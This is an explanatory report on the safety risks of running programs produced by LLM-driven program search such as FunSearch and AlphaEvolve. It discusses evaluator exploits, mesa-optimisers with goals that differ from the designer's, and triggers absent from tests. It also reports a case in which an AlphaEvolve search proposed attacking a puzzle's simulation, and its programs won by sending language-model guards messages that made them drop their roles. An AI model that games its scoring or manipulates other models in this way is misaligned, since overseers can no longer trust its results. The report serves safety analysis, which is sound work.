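# Risks of running programs written by algorithm-discovery and code-generating systems

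## How automated systems produce programs that people run

Program search is any automated process that generates many candidate programs and keeps those that score best on a test. Mathematicians use it to find new geometric arrangements, and companies use it to speed up the software in their data centres. Unlike a forecast or a proof, which a person can use just by reading it, a program has to be run. A running program can write to memory, delete files, assign work to machines or send messages, even if its user has no idea how it works.

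In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions, a restriction meant to limit the impact of a potentially dangerous AI (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). A design oracle answers with a design, here a program, which people then build or run. The restriction protects them less in this case because they carry out the answer themselves. In the thought experiment *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the narrator asks a future language model to design a fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works as promised and shares the plans online. The design could easily be turned into a bomb, but the narrator never thought to ask about that. People can start a program with a single command, which leaves them less time to notice a problem than building a generator does.

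In this report, the evaluator is the code that runs and scores a candidate program. The discovered program is the program that a search returns.

### A toy search for a sorting function

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list with as few comparisons as possible. She starts from selection sort, which finds the smallest item, moves it to the front and repeats this on the rest. On 1,000 items this always takes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons. Her evaluator runs each candidate program on a hundred shuffled lists of 1,000 items. It checks that each output is in order and holds the same items as the input, counts the comparisons, and returns the negative of the average count, so that a higher score is better. The starting program, or seed, scores −499,500.

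A large language model (a system that is trained on vast amounts of text and can write code) now receives the seed, its score and a request for a better version. The first program it writes crashes, and the search discards it. The second is insertion sort, which slides each item into place among the items before it and needs about 250,000 comparisons on a shuffled list. The search stores this program and includes both working programs, with their scores, in the next prompt. The model then writes merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two, using fewer than 9,000 comparisons. The loop continues until the budget runs out, and the programmer takes the top-ranked program.

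Whatever she left out of the evaluator did not affect the ranking. Merge sort usually uses extra memory, which her score did not measure. Had she checked only that the output was in order, a function that returned an empty list would have won with zero comparisons. This would be an evaluator exploit, a way of scoring well without solving the problem. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* contains a similar worked example, a "Sorting Optimization Campaign" with a budget of 250 programs and a score based on running time. Its prompt includes a request for a function that sorts in place, without a second copy of the list. A request in the prompt influences what the model writes, but the search enforces it only if the evaluator tests for it.

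### From genetic programming to FunSearch

Automated program writing is decades older than language models. In genetic programming, researchers keep a pool of programs and change them by mutation, which alters a piece of one program, and crossover, which splices two together. Superoptimisers, which date from the 1980s, look for a faster version of a program that already works. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) traces superoptimisation through systematic enumeration, genetic search, random sampling and reinforcement learning. It identifies the weakness of the older evolutionary methods as their handwritten rules for changing a program, which are hard to design and can miss what matters in a given field. A language model removes the need for such rules because it was trained on a great deal of human code and can propose edits a programmer might try.

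In December 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch, an early and influential system of this type. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2 and counted modulo 3, in which no three vectors lie on a line. The problem is to find the largest one. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, gave FunSearch three pieces of code. The first was an evaluator that returns the size of a set if it is a cap set and nothing otherwise. The second was a fixed skeleton that goes through the vectors in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line of three. The third was a short function that assigns the priorities, initially zero for every vector, and it was the only part that could change.

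Each round then ran as follows:

1. FunSearch drew two earlier programs from its database, with a preference for high scores and short code.
2. It put them in a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and added the opening line of a version 2.
3. The model, a Google code model named Codey that had no special training on the problem, wrote the rest of version 2.
4. An evaluator ran the new function inside the skeleton, within limits on time and memory.
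5. FunSearch discarded the program if it overran those limits or produced invalid output. Otherwise it stored the program with its score, and the program could appear in a later prompt.

The database was divided into separate populations, called islands, so that one early success could not replace every other approach. From time to time, FunSearch emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically used 15 processes to draw samples from the model and 150 to evaluate them, and they needed on the order of a million samples to get their results. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, compared with 496 in the best previous construction.

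### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, expands every part of this loop. The user starts with a working program, however crude, and marks the blocks of code that the system may rewrite. The rest of the code stays fixed, including the evaluation function, which Novikov and colleagues call *h*. This function maps a solution to one or more numbers, and the system searches for solutions that increase all of them.

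In each round the system draws a parent program from the database, along with other programs as inspiration. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, and the user can add equations, instructions or whole research papers. The model usually outputs an edit consisting of an exact passage from the parent's code and its replacement. The system applies the edit, runs the resulting child program through the evaluator, and stores it with its scores. Novikov and colleagues used two models together, Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

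Scoring can proceed in stages, so that a candidate faces harder tests only after it has done well on easier ones. Some qualities, such as the simplicity of a program, are hard to write into *h*, and the user can have a language model grade them instead. The database combines islands with a method named MAP-Elites, which preserves good programs of different types as well as the overall leaders. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems like this:

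| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code open to change | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, any language |
| Time to score one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores to maximise | One | One or several |

This design performs better because it builds on earlier programs. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same seed program every time, instead of programs from previous rounds, performance fell on both tasks they tried, one on matrix multiplication and one on packing spheres.

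Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the models, the program database and the component that builds prompts, while the customer must design and build the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends evaluating each candidate program in three stages. The harness first checks the program's syntax and structure without running its core logic, and gives a huge penalty, such as −10¹², if it fails. It then runs correctness tests in isolation and records the share passed. Finally, it measures speed or whatever else the customer wants to improve. Error messages go into later prompts, so the model has a description of the failure when it writes the next version.

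Much of the human effort also goes into the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that they spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. InfoQ's news report on the cloud release (2026) explains that this work is needed because the search will exploit whatever the evaluator fails to measure, for instance by producing fast code that is subtly wrong in cases the tests don't cover.

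### Present use

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company report dated May 7, describes where the system was in use a year after its launch. By then, Google engineers regularly used it to help design their next AI chips, or TPUs. It had also produced new rules for what a computer keeps in its fast cache memory, in two days instead of months. In Google's Spanner database, its new rules for merging stored data cut surplus writes to disk by 20%. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that plans power flows in electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which the network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%.

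AlphaEvolve became available to all Google Cloud customers on July 9, 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), published the same day, lists users in chemicals, retail, banking, chip-making and genomics. The logistics company FM Logistic reports warehouse routes 10.4% better than an already well-tuned baseline. The payments company Klarna reports doubling the training speed of one of its largest machine-learning systems.

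All these figures come from Google or its customers, and neither the May report nor the July announcements give the number of searches that ended without a useful program. In the May report, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean praises a chip circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon. The 2025 paper more modestly describes a TPU circuit change as a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits and that later design tools also found independently. If both passages concern the same circuit, the 2025 paper is the better guide to its importance.

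Program search is no longer limited to Google. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that appeared after AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another such system, reports results that match or beat AlphaEvolve's published ones on five of nine benchmark problems. Anyone with access to a language model and a few processors can therefore run this kind of search without Google's documentation or its advice on isolation.

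Most people who run machine-written code get it from a code assistant, which writes a program to fit a description in ordinary language. AlphaEvolve does not accept such requests. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says that users should supply code that already works and should not treat the system as a general-purpose developer assistant. Often, no evaluator has scored an assistant's program or ranked it against thousands of others. This leaves less opportunity for an evaluator exploit, but the user's own reading and a few trial runs may be the only checks on whether the program works. Google also offers an add-on that lets coding assistants set up and run AlphaEvolve searches, so the two kinds of system have begun to overlap.

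### Two moments of execution

The programs a search produces first run during scoring, when the evaluator executes them to measure how good they are, before anyone has read them. Reading them all would be impractical anyway because there are so many. Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or about one every five minutes, day and night. Google's service allows up to 100,000 programs, with a default limit of 100. An evaluator that checks syntax and structure first can reject some candidates without running them, but any candidate that passes runs at least once, even if it then scores badly.

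These candidates run wherever the evaluator runs. In Google's tutorial *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, beginners run them on their own computers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran them on Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers. The inputs at this stage are test data, and the operator can confine the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, write, contact or consume.

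The second moment comes when the winner goes into real use. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* describes the last step of the process as retrieving the best candidate, or a runner-up that better balances several scores, and building it into the production system. There is now only one program, and people have time to inspect it. Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering at the software company JetBrains, says in the July announcement that engineers there still own the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. Once released, the program handles real inputs, perhaps for years, with whatever access its job requires. A fault that would have delayed the evaluator by a few minutes now recurs every time the same conditions arise. The two moments need separate precautions, because the winner runs outside the evaluator's sandbox once it is in production, and a careful review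 of the winner comes too late to guard against the thousands of losing candidates that have already run.

### What a search returns

How much the second moment matters depends on what people wanted from the search. Sometimes they want a mathematical object, and the program is only a means of producing it. Once FunSearch had found its cap set, mathematicians could keep the 512 vectors and throw the code away. They can also check the set without trusting the code. Any two vectors determine exactly one third vector that completes a line, so they only need to confirm that for each of the 130,816 pairs, the third vector is not in the set. This shows that the set is valid, but not whether a larger one exists. In many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical runs, each candidate program searched for the object instead of constructing it directly. It received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such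 as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Several of these programs, run in succession, often produced the final object, and none of them had any further use.

Other searches return a fixed routine, such as a sorting function or a method for multiplying matrices, for which every input has a correct output. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers. It also rewrote the low-level code for attention, a central operation in language models, making it 32% faster in one important configuration. During the search, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. These covered only a sample of cases, so human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

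A heuristic that makes continuing decisions is harder to judge, because no single decision has a correct answer. Google's data centres use a scheduler named Borg to assign jobs to machines, and AlphaEvolve found a new formula for ranking the machines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The formula is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

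and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Consider a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free gives *c* = *m* = 0.25 and a score of −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free gives *c* = 0.5, *m* = 0.125 and a score of −4.875. The first machine wins. On the second, the job would have left 56 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to make use of it, and the two ratios in the formula penalise exactly this kind of imbalance.

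Novikov and colleagues developed the formula in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then installed it across Google's fleet. By their measurements, it recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. They call its decisions effectively correct by construction because it ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. This covers whether each placement is valid, but continued measurement is needed to check that placements stay efficient as workloads change. The team took a similar precaution with a heuristic that decides how to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks when Google trains its Gemini models. A poor choice there wastes time but doesn't change the product.

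Finally, a search can return a program that calls a language model. The online lesson *AlphaEvolve* gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. That system searches over the code of an AI agent, meaning the instructions and tools that surround a language model and turn its replies into actions. The lesson reports second-hand that the system raised the agent's score on a software-repair test from 20% to 50%. Such a program's behaviour depends on the model's replies as well as the code, so the same code can act differently after someone replaces the model.

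## Can a search for programs return an agent?

The Darwin Gödel Machine returns an agent because its designers set out to build one. An older worry in AI safety is that a search could return an agent nobody asked for, because the agent scores well. An agent here means a program that chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal. If a search for a better warehouse scheduling program returned an agent, the warehouse would be running a program that chooses how to pursue a goal, and its owners might have checked only that the schedules looked good.

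The worry combines three claims: that the program runs its own search, that this search covers effects on the outside world, and that its goal differs from the designer's. A chess program searches, but only over board positions. A self-driving car also plans its effects on the road, but its passenger chose the destination. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and an argument that establishes one does not support the others.

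### Tools and agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The part on "tool AI" appears in full in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the idea goes back to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can take the route, change the settings or ignore the advice. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in their instructions:

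- A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all modern software. He saw no reason to expect such a tool to trick its user, because neither of its steps is an instruction to bring about the best outcome. Some people had told him that a self-improving AI would inevitably become an agent. He replied that a tool could take part in an improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields another tool. Others thought that gathering data was already a risky action. He answered that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more.

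AlphaEvolve fits this description well. It finds the program with the highest score and reports it to a person, who decides what to do with it. But unlike a driving route, which a person still has to follow, a program may act without human approval once it is installed. Borg, the scheduler in Google's data centres, places jobs this way. As one commenter on Karnofsky's text put it, tools can be used to build agents. So even if the search is only a tool, the program it returns may be an agent and has to be examined separately.

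In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software only makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because human advice would not be worth getting. The same reasoning applies to many of the heuristics that companies now use program search to find.

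Karnofsky had sketched a tool as a loop that goes through all possible actions and keeps the best. Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that no program can do that for a hard problem. His example was the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new code, since nobody can do it by intuition alone. A planning tool that outdid them would also need to do original computer science and write its own programs. On this view, a sufficiently strong tool has to search for programs and run them while planning, long before it shows the user an answer.

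Yudkowsky also doubted that the user could check the summary. The full reason behind a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not confirm that the protein would fold as promised. Rewarding the tool for explanations that lead to good outcomes could also reward false explanations, since these may lead the user to the same outcomes. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists related failures, such as answers that manipulate users into asking easier questions. All of these failures depend on a score that reflects the user's reactions, which a count of comparisons in a sorting function does not.

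Nick Bostrom took up the dispute in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he treated a powerful tool as a search process and described two dangers. The solution might satisfy the formal criterion in a way the designers never intended. The search might also become dangerous while it runs, because a sophisticated search has to plan its own work, and a good plan for finding the answer could include acquiring more computers or preventing an interruption. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve manage their work much more simply, with rules that people wrote and a fixed budget.

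Some critics of Bostrom's argument point to constraint solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a list of conditions. An engineer can pause such a solver, inspect its state and predict exactly what it will do next, even if she can't predict the final result. This is a good reason to think no agent will emerge within the solver as it runs. It is a weaker reason to think the output won't be an agent when the output is itself a program. For example, a computer could list all possible programs in order of length. That procedure is about as transparent as a procedure can be, but the list would eventually include every agent that anyone could write.

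### Optimisers found by optimisers

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A system's effects alone therefore don't make it an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

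Sometimes an optimisation process finds a solution that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call the process the base optimiser and the solution a mesa-optimiser. The base optimiser selects solutions according to the base objective, and the mesa-optimiser selects its own outputs according to its mesa-objective. In a program search, the whole loop of model, database and evaluator is the base optimiser, and the evaluator's score is the base objective. The discovered program may not be an optimiser, in which case it has no mesa-objective.

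Taken literally, the definition covers a lot of ordinary code. Selection sort, the seed program in the toy search for a sorting function, searches the remaining items for the one that best meets an explicit criterion, being the smallest. A search inside a discovered program is therefore no cause for alarm until we know what it searches over and what it is for.

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why a base optimiser might favour a mesa-optimiser. One is the variety of situations that the solution has to handle. They measure optimisation in halvings of the space of possibilities. Let *P* be the total amount that the base optimiser can apply, *x* the amount that the solution applies each time it runs, *f*(*x*) the cost of finding a solution capable of *x*, and *N* the number of situations, each needing a completely different response. The optimisation available in each situation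 is then

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is 100*x*. With 10 situations, a base optimiser that does all the work in advance supplies 1,000 halvings in each, compared with 100 if it uses all of *P* to find a solution that searches for itself. With 1,000 situations, working in advance supplies 10 halvings in each, while the self-searching solution still supplies 100. The two approaches supply the same number at 100 situations. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. In particular, situations in real tasks usually have something in common, so work done in advance for one also helps with others.

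### The compression argument in numbers

The other reason is length. Suppose a program must respond correctly to a million situations, and each response takes 10 bits to write down, which allows for 1,024 possible responses. A table listing the right response to every situation takes 10 million bits. Another program might contain a rule for scoring responses and a loop that tries all 1,024 and returns the best. If this program takes 100,000 bits, it is a hundred times shorter than the table. With fewer than 10,000 situations, the table would be shorter.

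A search that selects for short programs will tend to pick a program that itself searches. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a single long maze. A list of every turn on the way out takes more space than a general method for finding paths. The search might therefore return a program that solves every maze, even though it was tested on only one.

Existing systems do favour short programs. FunSearch favoured short code when it chose programs for its prompts, and AlphaEvolve's programs run to hundreds of lines. A file of 300 lines of 40 characters holds 96,000 bits, close to the size of the searching program in the example. The table would fill more than a megabyte, far more than a language model can sensibly write in an edit.

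If the search rewards speed, it may favour a lookup table instead. Looking up one entry among a million takes about 20 yes-or-no steps. If scoring a response takes 1,000 steps, a program that tries all 1,024 responses takes about a million steps, making it roughly 50,000 times slower. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that penalising length favours mesa-optimisers, while penalising running time disfavours them.

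Combining the penalties on length and running time does not necessarily help. Levin complexity, a standard way to combine them, counts each doubling of the running time as one more bit of length. The searching program in the example takes about 2^16 times as long to run as the table, which adds about 16 bits to its score, but it is 9.9 million bits shorter. The table would score better only if each doubling counted as more than 600,000 bits.

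The comparison between a table and a search leaves out short rules. Borg's formula, which ranks any machine for any job in a single line of arithmetic, is shorter than a table or a search procedure and faster than most searches. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, which has simple rules for perfect play, so a base optimiser has nothing to gain from finding a program that searches. Selection for short programs favours any program that exploits a regularity in the problem. Search has the advantage in tasks like chess and Go, where positions vary enormously and no short rule plays well.

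Borg does contain a search that compares machines, but people wrote it. AlphaEvolve supplied only the function that scores each machine, just as FunSearch supplied only the priorities for a fixed procedure that built the cap set. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this division of labour as a possible safeguard. If designers write the optimisation by hand and leave only the objective to be learned, a further search inside the learned part would be less useful. However, designers don't have to work this way, and searches have also returned schedulers that themselves do heavy search.

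### Speed and minimal circuits

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether a strict enough demand for efficiency would rule out unwanted optimisers. He put the question in terms of Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. Each gate computes its output once, so a limit on the number of gates limits the total amount of computation. The hope is that a program with goals of its own needs extra computation to work out that solving the task serves those goals, and that a smaller circuit could solve the task without this step. Hubinger and colleagues state the idea as a "speculative conjecture" that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimiser.

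Abram Demski explains in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* why he doubts this. A lookup table, which people tend to imagine as the fastest solution, needs an entry for every possible input, so it has about a million entries for 20 bits of input and about a trillion for 40. If some procedure gives the right answers with a few million gates, the smallest circuit will use that procedure or a better one. A preference for small circuits therefore excludes only computations larger than the table, and textbook AI methods exist largely to get useful results with much less work than such a table requires. Demski adds that Hubinger and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, have each proposed a counterexample to the conjecture, though he considers neither conclusive because other definitions are possible.

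A stricter limit on running time has other problems. The amount of processing a human brain does for each thing it says or does has a roughly fixed maximum, so a person is, in Demski's terms, a linear-time algorithm, and any limit that lets a program keep producing output also permits something as capable as a person. A program can also spread a long calculation over many short steps. Demski imagines an AI traffic control system that must stay in service for a long time and advances a harmful calculation a little at each step.

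That scenario requires the program to carry information from one step to the next. Borg's formula can't, because it takes two numbers, returns a third and retains nothing. Hubinger and colleagues also list the ability to save and recall information among the features that make mesa-optimisers easier to find. Where the task allows it, denying a discovered heuristic any memory between calls is a simple restriction and much easier to enforce than a ban on search.

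The debate about shortest programs and smallest circuits concerns an idealised search that finds the true optimum. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve only sample programs from a language model, and these programs resemble code that people write. One obstacle that Hubinger and colleagues identify is that a process of small improvements can reach a mesa-optimiser only through a series of versions that each score well. An incomplete search procedure may not improve the score at all. This obstacle is weaker for a language model, which can write the whole procedure in one edit and has thousands of published search algorithms to draw on.

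### Programs that search within a mathematical problem

AlphaEvolve already returns programs that search, because its users ask for them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this the system's search mode and explains that a call to a language model is slow and expensive, whereas testing one more graph or set of points often takes a tiny fraction of a second. If each call produced only one construction, an ordinary handwritten search program could test far more of them.

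Each candidate is instead a heuristic that tries to improve on the best construction so far, and its score is that of the best construction it finds. A single call to the model can then produce a heuristic that tests millions of constructions. Heuristics that explore widely tend to do well early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do well near the end.

One of the problems was to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers, who also used AI, had reached 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but months of attempts had failed. The AlphaEvolve team told AlphaEvolve that the best set was probably close to symmetrical, with most of its points near the edges, and after a few days it found a set of 112. On a related problem in three dimensions, the team attributes its improvements to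 the thousands of unusual search methods that AlphaEvolve tried.

These heuristics are optimisers by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, since they compare candidates against an explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that developers typically use far more computation to train a system than to run it, which favours doing most of the optimisation in advance and so usually works against mesa-optimisers. Search mode reverses this incentive, because each call to the language model is expensive and it is more efficient to leave most of the work to the program.

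Even so, search mode is weak evidence for the original worry. Hubinger and colleagues call it meta-optimisation when the task itself is to optimise something, and they set this case aside because an optimiser is then the expected result. These programs search through sets of points, graphs and functions. A heuristic for the triangle problem has no representation of the computer it runs on or of the people who started it, and it cannot score an effect on either. The paper acknowledges that programs from search mode are hard to interpret, so a claim about all of them rests more on the nature of the task than on a reading of the code.

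### Whether the search reaches the outside world

Demski thinks that readers have paid too much attention to stories about how a mesa-optimiser might arise, including the argument from compression. He regards them as illustrations of a simpler argument:

1. A rich space of programs contains some mesa-optimisers with harmful goals, even if they are rare.
2. A powerful search narrows that space to the tiny fraction of programs that score very well.
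3. Some of the harmful mesa-optimisers also score very well.
4. There is therefore a chance that the search returns one.

The conclusion is hard to dispute because it holds whether the chance is one in ten or one in a trillion. Demski answers that safety requires a proof that the chance is small, and that no such proof exists. He is right that refuting one story about mesa-optimisers doesn't provide that proof. But someone deciding whether to run a particular program still needs a rough estimate of the chance, which depends a good deal on the subject of the task.

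An evaluator with a narrow objective contains little information about the world. The toy search for a sorting function uses shuffled lists of numbers, which contain no information about networks, passwords or people. A sorting program that planned its effects on such things would have to include a description of them. That description would never improve its score, so a preference for short code would tend to remove it. Demski himself asks whether some tasks are so much simpler than the world that a preference for simple solutions could rule out deception. Sorting and sphere packing look like good candidates, but predicting human text does not, because a program that does it well must already model people and their goals, and it needs little extra code to have goals of its own.

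Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting tasks for the same reason, and mention the option of building many separate AI services instead of one general system. Eric Drexler developed the case for such services in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He argued that even rapid, recursive improvement of AI doesn't depend on general-purpose agents. Program search with a narrow evaluator is close to what he had in mind.

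One weakness of the argument from narrow objectives is that, as Demski suggests, a short piece of added code might turn any harmless program into a harmful one that waits for a trigger absent from the tests. If so, the harmful version would be only slightly longer, and a mild preference for short code might not remove it. But the score would not favour the harmful version either, which leaves open where the extra code would come from.

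The more serious weakness in the argument is that the language model can also supply a program with information about the world. A model trained on a large part of the internet has information about email, cloud servers and human psychology before the search begins, and it can put this into any candidate it writes. The argument assumes that a program gets such information only through its score, as it would if the search altered code at random. A program also doesn't need a detailed picture of the world to affect it. Ten lines of code can send a message because the operating system and its libraries already contain the other code required.

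### Whether the goal differs from the designer's

If a search returns a program with its own objective, the evaluator has selected that objective only indirectly, by scoring what the program does. For example, suppose a system is trained to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. A system that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second system will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues, who give this example, call such a system pseudo-aligned because its objective matches the intended one on the training data but not everywhere else.

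"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives two reasons to expect that mesa-optimisers will often pursue a substitute for the intended goal. When many objectives fit the tests equally well, most of them will be wrong. A substitute may also take less computation to pursue than the real goal. A penalty on running time makes mesa-optimisers less likely to appear, but it also rewards any that do appear for pursuing a substitute that is quick to compute.

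In search mode, the evaluator usually filters out a mismatch of this kind. A heuristic that optimized the wrong objective would return a poor set of points, and the search would reject it once the evaluator computed the set's true score. A heuristic with a strange objective that happens to return a good set does no harm, because mathematicians keep the points and discard the code.

A program in continuing use gets no such check on each decision. A discovered warehouse scheduler, for example, might search for the plan with the shortest predicted walking distance. The company wants orders packed on time, and when the mix of orders changes, the plan that scores best could stop serving that goal. The scheduler would then competently pursue the wrong objective. This would meet all three parts of the worry in a modest form, because the plans affect real workers and parcels. The damage would still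 be limited to bad warehouse plans, because the scheduler can produce nothing else. How much harm a mismatched goal can do depends heavily on which actions the program can choose from.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that machine-learning systems of the time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, but left open whether later systems would. Their case relies on theory and invented examples, partly because the inner workings of neural networks are hard to interpret.

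### Programs that call a language model

The clearest examples of discovered programs that act on something outside themselves are those that call a language model. The AlphaEvolve team gave candidate programs no access to a language model in nearly all of its mathematical problems, but *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* closes with two experiments that allowed it. One was a logic puzzle in which three guards stand before three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one answers truthfully only about the prize behind a particular door. The program could ask the guards two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

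Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should win $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the cheap models often misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The notes AlphaEvolve generated with the code then identified the guards as the weak point and proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules. Later programs sent the guards misleading messages designed to make them drop their roles, and the last of these programs won $110 every time.

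The evaluator did not describe manipulation. The knowledge that a model can be talked out of its role came from the model that wrote the candidates, and it entered the programs even though the puzzle was narrow. The winning program asked fixed questions and opened a door according to the replies. It did no searching and had no objective of its own, since the search for effective words took place entirely in the loop that produced it. An inspector who looked only for mesa-optimisers would have passed this program, although it worked by manipulating other systems.

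*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by Veedrac, offers a general explanation for results like this. It describes a fictional model that only predicts text and has no wants, lasting memory or long-term plans. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. The user asks for a better way, and the model returns a short script. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each one, and runs whatever code the model returns.

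Once started, the script is an agent with a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. Veedrac argues that no hidden motive is needed to explain why the model wrote it, because the model gives good answers and an agent is often a good answer to a request for results. Veedrac locates the danger in the pressure for ever better answers, which does harm partly through agents. On this account, a program isn't safe just because the system that produced it isn't an agent.

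In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines that, if the user had run it, copies of the script might have multiplied, coordinated and improved one another until no one could control them. That part is speculation and depends on a long series of lucky steps, as Veedrac partly admits by saying that the code might simply have crashed. The script itself is only a few lines long, and any competent programmer could write it.

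Researchers now search for such programs on purpose. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) treat any system as an agent if it uses large AI models as components and solves tasks by planning, using tools and working through several steps. Their method, Meta Agent Search, starts with an archive of agents designed by people. A language model reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as a single function that takes a task and returns an answer. The model checks twice that the idea is new, then tests the function on sample problems, making up to five attempts to repair any errors. The method then adds the function and its score to the archive.

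One experiment used simple puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-4 wrote the agents over 25 rounds, and the agents called the cheaper GPT-3.5. The best agent combined ideas from several earlier rounds, including having simulated experts criticise each draft answer. It outperformed all five human-designed agents in the comparison. In other experiments, discovered agents beat human-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on reading comprehension and by 14.4 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems.

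The procedure is almost identical to the search for a sorting function. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) reduces it to a loop of sampling, evaluating and storing, and lists other agent-design systems that use the same loop, such as AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong. The crucial difference is that Hu and colleagues supplied a framework of under 100 lines with a ready-made function for calling a language model. Once candidates can call the language model, the search does not need to discover planning or a model of the world, because the language model provides both.

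The agents in these experiments had little scope to act. They received a question, called a model several times and returned an answer, and the benchmark set their goals. Hu and colleagues argue that agents written as code are easier to debug than other designs and that this helps safety, since people can often read the code. Such an agent could also call a search engine, a database or a company's email system if its framework included them. Whoever sets up the search decides what the framework includes before the first candidate runs.

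## Programs that exploit the code that scores them

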